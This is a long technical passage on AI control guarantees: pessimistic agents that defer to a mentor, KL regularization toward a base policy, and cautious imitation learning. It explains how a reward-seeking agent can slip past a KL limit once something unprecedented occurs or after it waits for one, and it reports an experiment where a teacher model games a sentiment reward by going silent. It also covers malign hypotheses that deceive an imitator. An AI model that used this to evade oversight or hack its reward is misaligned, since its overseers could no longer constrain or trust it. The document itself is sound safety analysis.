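A program can check for the event by counting heads and tails, which takes little computation. By the precedent theorem, the agent will therefore probably not make the event happen by its own action if β is high enough. But the event is certain at every β, so for high β it must almost always happen for the first time on a step where the mentor flips the coin. Cohen and Hutter don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the two theorems together.

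At a low β, the doom model for the event may be outside the covering set. An agent that knows the reward for heads will then choose heads every time. The 233rd heads in a row will take the odds past 99 to 1, and the agent itself will have caused the event.

Now suppose that β is high enough to put the doom model in the covering set, that the other models in the set agree with the true one, and that the agent knows the mentor's policy. The agent chooses heads 232 times. The odds are then just under 99 to 1 and one more heads would complete the event, so choosing heads has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent's best plan is to choose tails and then alternate. (It could fit in an extra heads after about a hundred steps, but with γ = 0.9 that is too far away to matter.)

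| Position | Agent's best plan | Mentor's policy | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heads short of the event | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.66% |
| One step later, after a tails | 0.763 | 0.750 | 0 |

When the event is one heads away, the mentor's policy is worth 0.013 more than the agent's plan. The agent defers to the mentor if the random number Z is smaller than that gap, which happens with probability 0.66 percent if Z is uniform between 0 and 2. The mentor then flips his coin as usual, and heads completes the event, so each visit to this position has about one chance in 300 of ending in the event. The agent returns to this position every second step, and after a thousand visits the chance that the event still hasn't happened is about 4 percent.

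Once the event has happened, the next reward rules out the doom model. The agent can then choose heads every time, a plan with value 1, and no longer has a reason to defer. This is consistent with Corollary 7, since the probability of deferring goes to zero, but only after a mentor step has completed the event.

The same pressure arises whenever avoiding an event leaves the agent with a plan worth less than the mentor's policy. Corollary 6 rules out a lasting shortfall, so the agent keeps deferring from time to time until either the shortfall disappears or one of the mentor's steps causes the event and lifts the restriction. At the reservoir, an operator willing to go a little above some water level may earn more than an agent that has to stop just below it. If so, the agent will keep handing him control of the gates at exactly that level.

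Nobody is harmed if an observer decides that a coin is biased, and Cohen and Hutter suggest that people might be glad the agent can see that heads brings more reward. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the event is harmless. If heads were replaced by storing water, and 99 percent certainty by a dangerous water level, the same steps could lead to a flood.

### Making the handover an event

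A defender of the guarantee can again choose a different event, as Cohen does for delayed catastrophes. The new event could be that the latest action leaves the mentor in a history where his ordinary conduct is dangerous, since this is also a set of histories. More precisely, this handover event happens when the operator, if he took over at the next step, would have at least a 1 percent chance of completing the three-part closure. An agent that leaves the outlet shut with the reservoir full on April 30, the day before the inspection, causes the handover event. If the event has no precedent and its doom model is in the covering set, the agent will instead open the outlet or defer to the operator, who opens it every April. With the outlet open, the reservoir can handle the storm even while the spillway is closed.

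To test for the handover event, a program has to predict what the operator will do in a history he has never been in. His record contains only inspections at low water, so it fits "he inspects on the first of May" and "he inspects on the first of May if the water is low" equally well. The two predictions differ only when the water isn't low, which is the case that matters. Each version of the test has its own doom model, and the covering set needs only one correct model, so the agent doesn't need to know which prediction is right. But the correct model needs enough weight, and its description must now include facts about the operator as well as the gates. If describing his habits takes five extra terms of 6 bits each, and each bit halves the weight, then 1 − β must be about a billion times smaller.

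Thirty bits might describe one of the operator's habits, but a test for everything dangerous he might do would need something close to a full model of his judgment, running within the agent's computing limits. If the agent might defer for several days in a row, the test would also have to forecast the readings he will see and his response to each.

The designers could test for what the operator would do if he took over now, which avoids predicting when the agent will defer. But this test will flag many situations in which the agent would have kept control and nothing would have gone wrong. Testing for the actual risk would also require computing the agent's probability of deferring, which brings back the problem of a world-model that computes the agent's own decisions.

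Even a perfect test leaves a problem, because the mentor exception also applies to the handover event. In the coin example, the handover event happens when the observer's odds come within one heads of 99 to 1, so an agent that avoids it will stop two heads short. If the agent defers there and the coin lands heads, the mentor has caused the handover event. The agent can then be one heads short, and another flip can complete the original event. Adding events for three heads short, then four, and raising β to cover them all can only delay this outcome if the observer's hypothesis is close enough to a fair coin, because Theorem 15 holds at every β.

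The reservoir is a more favorable case. An operator who opens the outlet every April won't leave it shut with the reservoir full on the eve of an inspection, even if the agent hands him a full reservoir on April 29. His chance of causing the handover event is close to zero in every history, so the exception matters little. The reply therefore works when the agent might cross a boundary between safe and dangerous histories but the mentor, acting as usual, would not. It doesn't work for the coin-flipping mentor, who crosses every such boundary by chance.

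The designers can also make the mentor safer. If the operator always reads the gauge and checks both sets of gates before he closes anything, he won't complete the closure on the first of May, and no program has to predict him. This requires someone to know which combinations he should check for. Reservoir engineers can list the dangerous settings of two sets of gates, but they can't list failures nobody has thought of.

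## Familiar actions in changed circumstances

In the changed-circumstances form of the objection, the actions have a harmless precedent. Suppose the operator has filled the reservoir and closed both the spillway and outlet gates in each of five dry autumns. The event "spillway and outlet are closed with the reservoir full" has happened, so the doom model for that event has no weight left. The agent now makes the same three moves in a season that brings a storm.

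But repeated actions can still be unprecedented in some respects. The event "spillway and outlet are closed with the reservoir full, after more than 50 millimeters of rain in a day" has never happened, so its doom model is intact. An event of this kind can protect the dam only if the agent's instruments record enough of the change.

### A change the instruments record

If the agent reads a rain gauge, a program can check for the event described above with very little computation. Describing this event takes three more terms than describing the closure alone: "rain in a day", "above" and "50 millimeters". If each term takes 6 bits and each further bit halves the weight, 1 − β must be about 260,000 times smaller than for the closure alone.

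The agent may have closed the gates before the rain began. Once the gauge passes 50 millimeters, leaving them closed is the action that would cause the event, so the agent opens a gate or defers. The two-day storm would bring 2 million cubic meters more water than there is room for. The outlet can release that much in a day, so opening it by the end of the first day is just soon enough. If the record included a weather forecast, the agent could respond before the storm arrived.

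This protection is narrower if it rained during earlier closures. If 20 millimeters fell in a day during one of the autumn closures, a closure "in any rain" has a precedent, and only events with a threshold above 20 millimeters can still stop the agent. Those events protect the dam as long as the rainfall during the wettest closure on record was well below the dangerous amount.

### A change that shows only as a pattern

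Now suppose the hillside upstream has lost its forest and sheds rain faster. No instrument measures forest cover, but the record contains both rainfall and inflow. The average share of rain that reaches the reservoir within a day was 30 percent before the clearing and is 45 percent after it. In both cases the share varies between rainfalls with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a single rainfall is weak evidence that the forest is gone.

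An event can refer to an average, for example "both sets of gates are closed with the reservoir full, and the last nine rainfalls averaged more than 40 percent within a day". Such an event is still easy to check, but its description may need eight more terms than a description of the closure alone. If it does, 1 − β must be about 3 × 10¹⁴ times smaller.

The designers' language would also have to favor averaging over a suitable number of rainfalls. An average over only a few often exceeds 40 percent by chance while the forest is standing. If the operator makes an autumn closure at such a time, the event then has a harmless precedent. The figures below assume that the rainfalls are independent and normally distributed, and that each of the five closures followed a separate set of them.

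| Rainfalls in the average | Chance that the five closures already set a precedent | Chance that the average passes 40 percent after the clearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 63% |
| 3 | 48% | 72% |
| 9 | 11% | 84% |

The longest average is the most reliable, but it needs nine rainfalls after the clearing, and the first of them may be the storm. An agent that learns in the ordinary way, starting with even odds between the two averages, also needs about nine rainfalls to reach odds of 99 to 1.

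### A change no instrument records

Suppose a landowner clears the hillside in August and no rain falls before the closure. The record is then the same as it would have been with the forest standing, so any event that includes the dangerous closure also includes the safe one. The event "the sixth such closure" might stop the agent, but it would have the same effect if the forest were still there.

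The remaining protection comes from the agent's uncertainty about what it can't observe. Suppose a plan to close both sets of gates has a value of 0.80 with the forest and 0.05 without it, while a plan to leave the outlet open has a value of 0.60 either way. One world-model gives the forest a 2 percent chance of having disappeared this year. In that model the closure is worth

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.785

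In another world-model, the landowner cleared the hillside in August, and the closure is worth 0.05. Both models fit the record. The agent closes the gates if the covering set contains only the first model, but leaves the outlet open if the set also contains the second, because the worst case for closing is then 0.05.

The steps in the proof of the precedent theorem also give a bound for this case, which is derived here. By Doob's inequality, the probability that the true world-model's weight ever falls to 1 − β is at most (1 − β)/w(μ). While the weight stays above 1 − β, the true model is in the covering set, and no plan's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. For the bound to be useful in the case of the cleared hillside, the designers must apply it to the world-model that includes the clearing as a fact. That model has to specify the date of the clearing, and picking one day out of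 about 4,000 takes 12 bits, so 1 − β must be about 4,000 times smaller for the same bound than if the true model needed no date.

A β that high also admits models in which a gate has jammed unseen or the dam has cracked since Tuesday, so the agent will defer to the operator more often. Deferring may help if the operator drives past the hillside on his way to work and notices something the agent can't observe. But Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor, here the operator, chooses based only on the history the agent also has, so their theorem doesn't cover anything he notices on the road.

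The designers can also record more. A yearly satellite photograph of the hillside would turn the clearing into something an event can name.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows how much the precedent for an action depends on which record is consulted. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket veered off course on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, then broke up and exploded.

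The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a sensor unit with its own computer. The unit's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked. One part of the software aligns the unit before lift-off and has no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need this. The engineers kept it anyway, and the board presumed they did so because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

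The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required. A backup unit with identical software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

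The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. Horizontal velocity had such a margin on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on Ariane 5's.

Suppose an agent like Cohen and Hutter's, with the earlier Ariane 4 flights as its history, had decided whether to launch flight 501 and whether to keep the alignment software running. Whether the flight counted as new would have depended on what that history contained.

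| Contents of the record | Is flight 501 new? |
|---|---|
| The steps the alignment software carries out | No, they match those on Ariane 4 |
| The type of rocket | Yes, before launch |
| Measured horizontal velocity | Yes, but only during the flight |
| The planned trajectory | Yes, before launch |

The new type of rocket would have been enough to make the launch unprecedented, but it was also new for every other reused part, including those that worked, so its newness did not single out the part that failed. An agent that stopped because the launch was unprecedented would have handed the decision to people who were ready to launch.

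Measured velocity is more directly related to the fault. Exceeding the highest earlier horizontal velocity would probably have had a precedent, since some Ariane 4 flights must have been slightly faster than all those before them, but running the alignment software at more than twice that velocity would have had none. If velocity rises in proportion to time, Ariane 5 reached that point about 16 seconds after lift-off, leaving roughly 14 seconds to switch off the alignment software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board later recommended switching it off immediately after lift-off.

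Checking the unit against the planned trajectory would have revealed the problem on the ground. The project had the trajectory data, but its partners had agreed to leave the data out of the unit's specification, so nobody who checked the unit against the specification could see the mismatch. The manufacturer didn't test the unit on the new trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the two units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure, and simulations after the accident reproduced it using the actual trajectory. Its recommendations include putting trajectory data into specifications and tests, and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives.

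The automatic shutdown was also a familiar action in changed circumstances. The Ariane program had prepared for random hardware faults, which seldom strike two units at once, so it made sense to stop the faulty computer and switch to the backup. But a design error in shared software stops both computers. The board also criticized the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it is faulty until shown to be correct, which is close to the pessimistic agent's attitude toward anything new.

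### Staying close to a trusted policy

The pessimistic agent becomes more careful when it meets something new. With a more common method of keeping an agent near trusted behavior, new situations can make the agent less careful. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a negative result about this method. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence the following year (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). Its title echoes the name of Corollary 12, but it studies a different agent from the pessimistic one.

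The method is KL regularization, a penalty for departing from a base policy. The agent pursues reward, and the designers either subtract the penalty from the reward or set a limit on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure:

KL(agent ‖ base) = average of ln(agent's probability for its actions ÷ base policy's probability for them)

The divergence is an average over the actions the agent would take, measured in nats. Cohen and colleagues calculate it over the agent's whole future up to a horizon, using the observations that make it largest. They wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were agents of this kind, with a base policy trained purely to predict text.

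The operator who stores or releases water each evening with equal probability can serve as a base policy. An agent that stores every evening adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to its KL divergence from that policy each time. With a limit of 10 nats, it can be certain to store on at most 14 evenings in a row. If the operator would never take some action, giving that action any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. A KL limit therefore restrains long, improbable runs that Corollary 12 would permit, provided that the base policy is the operator's actual policy.

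### How an imitation leaves room for other behavior

Nobody has a formula for the operator's policy, so the designers would train a program to imitate him and use the imitation as the base policy. A Bayesian imitation keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about the operator and averages their predictions.

Training makes the imitation give high probability to what the operator does, but it doesn't force the probability of everything else to zero. Suppose the operator would never open a certain valve, but the imitation gives opening it a 1 percent chance. The divergence of his policy from the imitation is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that always opens the valve diverges from the imitation by 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the operator's real policy is infinite.

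Further evidence shrinks such errors in familiar situations, but it can't in a situation that has never occurred. Suppose the reservoir freezes over for the first time. One hypothesis is that the operator keeps choosing at random after a freeze, and another is that he stores every evening after a freeze. Both fit the record equally well, so a careful imitator can't rule out the second. Suppose the imitator gives the second hypothesis a weight of one in a thousand.

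After the freeze, the agent stores every evening. The imitation treats each of the agent's choices as evidence of how the operator behaves, so the second hypothesis gains weight and storing soon looks normal.

| Evenings of storing in a row | Cost against the operator's policy | Cost against the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 nats | 6.2 nats |
| 20 | 13.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 40 | 27.7 nats | 6.9 nats |
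| 100 | 69.3 nats | 6.9 nats |

Switching to the new behavior uses up some of the agent's limit, but continuing it uses almost none. With the imitation as base policy, a limit of 10 nats therefore never stops the agent, though it would have done so after 14 evenings if the base policy were the operator himself.

The agent needs only some hypothesis under which the operator would do what earns the most reward, even if he has no habit of storing water. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a hypothesis will carry noticeable weight, because "find the actions that earn the most reward and take them" has a short description, and an imitator that favors simple hypotheses gives more weight to those with short descriptions.

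### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 makes the argument exact for an ideal imitator. It assumes that the imitator is a Solomonoff predictor, whose weights halve with each bit of a hypothesis's program. A trusted person has chosen the first actions in the record. The agent maximizes a computable utility function U with values from 0 to 1 over a fixed number of steps, and it forecasts observations with the same predictor. An event E has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the best attainable value, some policy then has a value above v and satisfies

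KL(policy ‖ imitation) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)] × ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program for each item, ξ is the probability that the imitator gives to the whole record so far, and d is a constant that doesn't depend on the event or the length of the record. (The published statement divides by log 2. The proof supports the tighter form given here, in nats.)

For each hypothesis about the trusted person, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows the reward-seeking policy. The twin's program is longer by Δ, the number of bits in the square brackets, so the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The ratio stays the same until E because the two make the same predictions. The twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief when E happens. The penalty for following the reward-seeking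 policy is then at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

If Δ were 100 bits, the total would be 69 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. K(v × ξ) is the hardest term in the brackets to judge. Cohen and colleagues note that v can be chosen to make the product simple, though this may lower the value somewhat. For a record with a probability of one in 2 to the power of a billion, and a target within 1 percent of the best value, the term is perhaps 50 bits. This is a rough estimate that is not in the paper. The term grows roughly with the logarithm of the record's length.

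The theorem doesn't show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful unless we also assume that the reward imperfectly represents what the designers want and that getting nearly maximal reward requires something dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure maximal reward by taking control of how people assign it. If honest work earned almost as much reward, a policy that passed the target might be harmless.

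An agent under a KL limit can benefit from waiting, because it uses none of its KL allowance while it behaves like the imitation and can use all of it after the first sufficiently simple new event. It may also benefit from causing such an event if it can do so easily. By contrast, Corollary 14 shows that, with high probability, the pessimistic agent gains nothing by causing an unprecedented event.

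More training data helps little. A longer record already contains more of the simple events, so the agent may have to wait for a more complicated one, but Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T begins". However long the record is, some later step number has a very short description, such as a one followed by a million zeros.

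Replacing KL divergence with another measure can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. If the base policy perfectly copied an operator who would never follow a disastrous plan, a KL limit would at least prevent the agent from following it, but a total variation limit of 0.01 would let the agent follow it 1 percent of the time.

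### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without further training, plays the student. After each student reply, a second program scores its sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score is the agent's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral also serves as the agent's base policy.

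The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy rewarding enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built an agent that receives a total KL budget for each conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

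With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. Shorter turns left room for more rewards, and the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used most of its budget on the switch to silence and succeeded only part of the time.

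Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent. It also judged the untrained teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat teacher in 71 percent of pairs and more so than the 20-nat teacher in 96 percent.

Behavior with a penalty of 10 nats has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent has moved further from the human text than from the base model, as the theory predicts. But they did not count such conversations, so this part of the evidence rests on their judgment of what is plausible.

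They then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same limits on total divergence. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token had halved. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and earns a high reward here, but its simplicity does not come from maximizing reward, so the claim that reward-seeking policies have short descriptions remains untested. Also, no unprecedented event triggers the switch, Mixtral only roughly resembles a Bayesian imitator, and the outcome is rude rather than catastrophic. A reward that gave nothing for an empty reply might well have led to different behavior.

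Training by trial and error may also limit how much leftover probability an agent can exploit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tests this indirectly on language models that play short text puzzles.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the player normally uses a default tool on each obstacle, but the rule may have changed so that only another tool works. Across 400 training runs, the researchers could predict whether a model would learn the new action from how often it would take that action and win before training. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts has only a 1 percent chance of ever seeing a one-in-a-million behavior succeed. This limit does not apply to the agent in Theorem 1, which finds its policy by planning. It also matters less when partial steps earn reward, as each empty reply did for the teacher.

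### What carries over to the pessimistic agent

The proofs of the negative theorem and the precedent theorem use nearly the same construction, but the negative theorem does not weaken the precedent theorem. Each proof adds a hypothesis that agrees with an ordinary one until an event and then departs from it, so observations made before the event can't count against it. The agent plans for the worst case, so a small weight on the doom model, which is a hypothesis about the world, is enough to block an action. The twins in the KL theorem are hypotheses about the trusted person, and a small weight on them is enough to permit an action because the imitation averages over them.

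The pessimistic agent also keeps hypotheses about its mentor, and these are just as unreliable in new situations. It may sample a model in which the operator handles a frozen reservoir very well. That error makes the agent more likely to defer, but the real operator then chooses the action, and the agent never carries out an action chosen by its model of him.

This safeguard disappears if the designers let a trained imitation stand in for the operator, for instance at night. A highly pessimistic agent defers most readily when every available action is new, which is when the imitation is least reliable. The precedent theorem would still hold with the imitation as the mentor, but nobody would have grounds to trust that mentor with a first occurrence. Under the motto "Don't do anything I mightn't do", Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitation as the base policy for KL regularization.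 This imitation asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

Proposition 2 also affects how long the pessimistic agent needs a mentor. The agent is forced to defer to the mentor only finitely many times, but the last time may come extremely late, because events with short descriptions can lie extremely far in the future.

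## Guarantees about whole courses of events

The precedent theorem covers a combination of steps only if the combination is itself an event with enough weight. Other guarantees cover every combination, including those with no short description. Some of these guarantees rely on a stronger property than precedent, namely that an action is safe in the state where the agent takes it.

At the reservoir, safety can be measured as the chance that the dam never overtops under the best later plan. An action is safe in the present state if taking it leaves this chance unchanged on average. Suppose the outlet gates take three days to reopen after a closure, and a storm has a 5 percent chance of arriving in that time. Closing the outlet leaves the chance of never overtopping at 100 percent if the spillway is open, but lowers it to 95 percent if the reservoir is full and the spillway is closed. The operator's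 forty earlier closures are a precedent in both cases, although closing the outlet is safe only in the first.

If each action in a sequence preserves the best chance still attainable of avoiding catastrophe, the whole sequence preserves it, however long it is. If each action lowers that chance by at most η on average, n actions lower it by at most n × η. For example, thirty actions that each lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points lower it by at most 3 points together, whether or not their risks are independent. Good precedents for each action don't provide a similar limit for the sequence. Filling the reservoir and closing the spillway may not lower the chance at all, but then closing the outlet may lower it by 5 points or destroy the dam, even though all three actions have equally good records.

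An agent can't look up which actions are safe, so each of the designs below either learns this from a mentor or copies the mentor closely enough that it doesn't need to know.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an agent that receives no reward and only tries to act as its mentor would. They want events to unfold much as they would have if the mentor had made every choice.

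Copying single actions accurately is not enough, because one mistake can lead to a situation the mentor would never have reached, where further mistakes are more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that bounds a copy's total error over T steps by T²ε if it errs with probability ε per step in the situations the mentor reaches. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, although the copy would average only 0.1 errors along the mentor's own path. Earlier guarantees also assumed that the environment restarts after each episode, so they don't cover lasting damage such as a ruined reservoir.

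Their imitator keeps weighted models of the mentor and follows this procedure at each step.

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. The designers choose α.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives.
3. It takes each action with exactly that probability.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the mentor to choose.

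Suppose the imitator must decide whether to store or release water tonight, and it has three models of the operator.

| Model of the operator | Weight | Stores | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leans toward storing | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Always stores | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps the first two models. It stores with probability 0.5, releases with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three models and asks with probability 0.5. It never releases on its own, because the third model assigns zero probability to the operator releasing.

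The kept set always includes any model with at least a share α of the total weight. By the martingale argument behind the precedent theorem, a true model that starts with weight w stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the imitator's probability of taking any given action on its own is at most the mentor's probability of taking it. If the imitator asks the mentor with probability θ, the mentor's answers add at most θ times the mentor's probability of that action, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the mentor always chose.

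These factors multiply across steps. If the imitator asks with probability 0.1 at each of twenty steps, any course of events is at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely as under the mentor alone. Corollary 12 gives no such bound, because it only separates actions the mentor might take from those he never would.

This comparison also covers the inspection on the first of May. The operator lowers the water every April, so he is very unlikely to face a full reservoir on inspection day when he makes every choice. This remains unlikely with an imitator that rarely needs to ask. The guarantee doesn't help when the operator would have lost the dam anyway, for example because he didn't know the hillside had lost its forest. It also requires the environment to respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chose it.

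### Twenty heads in a row

On his own, the coin-flipping mentor gets twenty heads in a row about one time in a million.

As long as the true model stays in the imitator's kept set, heads is most likely when the set also contains "always heads from now on". The imitator then chooses heads half the time and asks the mentor the other half. The mentor's coin lands heads half the time, so the total chance of heads is 3/4. The chance of twenty heads is therefore at most (3/4)²⁰, or 0.3 percent, plus the chance α/w that the true model leaves the set. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound is 1.3 percent. It is derived here from the definition of the imitator, and it is cautious because the first tails the mentor flips would eliminate "always heads".

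Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's own bound, Theorem 5, applies to any event over the first t steps. Let p be the event's probability if the mentor makes every choice. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model always in the set, is at most

t²s / (ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)))³

where R = t²s/(27p) and s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

This bound is useless for twenty heads because it exceeds one, which no probability can. It is about 8.5 even when α and w both equal one, the most favorable values possible, and about 4.5 billion when w = 0.1 and α = 0.001. With the latter settings, the bound over twenty steps would fall to 1 percent only if the event had a probability of about one in 10¹¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ under the mentor.

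The theorem becomes informative for very long runs, because the probability of a run of heads falls faster than the other terms grow. With the same settings, the bound reaches 1 percent at about 150 trillion heads. The theorem therefore mainly establishes a limit. As an event's probability under the mentor goes to zero, so does its probability under the imitator, and an event that is impossible under the mentor is also impossible under the imitator as long as the true model is in the set.

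Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed the theorem for harms with no upper limit. They argue that people tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a bad outcome but keep the chance of a devastating one below 1 percent, so an increase from one in a billion to 1 percent should cause much more concern than an increase from 1 to 2 percent. Earlier guarantees, which assumed a maximum loss, didn't reflect this difference.

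### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

An imitator that copies its mentor this closely has little room to improve on him. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose using it, instead of the ordinary Bayesian imitation, as the base policy for a reward-seeking agent under a KL limit. The ordinary imitation let the agent at the frozen reservoir store water indefinitely while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence.

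Suppose that after the first freeze the kept set includes both "he chooses at random" and "he stores every evening". The cautious imitation gives storing a probability of 0.5 and releasing a probability of zero. Twenty evenings of storing now give a divergence of 13.9 nats, the same as against the operator's real policy. The figure against the ordinary imitation is 6.9 nats. A limit of 10 nats again allows only fourteen such evenings. The agent can't release water on its own, because that would make the divergence infinite, so it has to ask.

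While the true model is in the set, the cautious imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, so the agent's divergence from the imitation is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Any policy within the limit for the imitation is therefore also within the limit for the person. The principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" means that the cautious imitation permits an action only if every model in the set gives the trusted person some chance of taking it, whereas an ordinary imitation permits anything the evidence can't rule out.

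The result that the true model stays in the set assumes that the data come from the trusted person, so the imitation must not count the agent's own choices as evidence about that person. In the frozen reservoir, the "stores every evening" model started with a weight of one in a thousand. If the agent stored on thirty evenings and the imitation learned from them, the true model would be left with about a millionth of the weight and might drop out of the set.

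A KL limit also restrains rare events less than its size suggests. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can produce twenty heads with a probability of up to 76 percent, although the coin-flipping mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Capping the agent's probability at 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.08 nats. These figures follow from the definition of KL divergence and hold even if the base policy is identical to the mentor's.

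Sometimes no action is acceptable because the kept models disagree about everything. Cohen and colleagues then let the agent refuse to act and, ideally, ask for help. They suggest giving interrupted histories a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever the limit allows it.

The researchers could not test the proposal because nobody knows how to approximate this kind of imitation with a practical amount of computation. One possible approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action. The researchers are reluctant to endorse this method where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis.

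### How often the agent must ask

The imitator would be perfectly safe but useless if it always asked. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is at most s, the quantity in Theorem 5. The probability of asking must therefore go to zero, but the imitator may keep asking indefinitely. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in its first million.

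In a toy simulation, the imitator asked its mentor far less often than the bound allows. The mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the pattern of recommendations stops matching their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 models of her, one of which is true. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her an average of 487 times per run, about 4 percent of the roughly 12,000 recommendations due, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ at the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴. So the bound can be extremely loose, but the simulation's models differ in only twelve simple features, and a human mentor would be much harder to describe.

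Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case in which the imitator has to ask very often. His description appears in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post in which the imitator's designers announced their paper. The post is about hypotheses that are themselves goal-seeking programs and might predict the mentor well until a false prediction serves their goals.

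Suppose an agent has 1,000 decisions to make and 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about its mentor, one of which is true. At one unknown decision, all 999 false hypotheses predict that the mentor would take the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, a different false hypothesis makes a wrong prediction and the rest are correct. The agent can't tell whether the hypothesis that differs from the others is false or the only true one, so it has to ask the mentor. Until the catastrophic decision arrives, each answer eliminates only one false hypothesis.

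The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the initial weight of the true hypothesis. Theorists usually hope it will grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably below 1/2^(10¹⁴).

Vanessa Kosoy replied with a sketch of a method that requires fewer questions. She assumed that there are two possible actions, every hypothesis makes definite predictions, and the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. She also assumed that malign hypotheses, which would deliberately mislead the agent, have a combined weight of at most ε. The agent discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. At each decision, it adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that favor each action. It takes the action with more weight if the lead exceeds ε or if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks.

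If one side leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses can't have reversed the result, so the agent does what it would have done without them, which Kosoy assumed is safe. Otherwise, while most of the weight remains, the sides are nearly equal and each answer eliminates about half of the weight. After roughly log₂(1/ε) answers, the weight left is comparable to ε. Each later answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, which adds roughly ε/δ questions. With δ at one in a million and ε at one in a thousand, the total is about 1,010 questions, compared with a million if the total were 1/δ.

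If all the wrong hypotheses in Christiano's case are malign, together they have 999 times the weight of the true one, so Kosoy's agent might still ask 999 questions. Her reply shows that the number of questions depends on this ratio, not on how small the true hypothesis's weight is.

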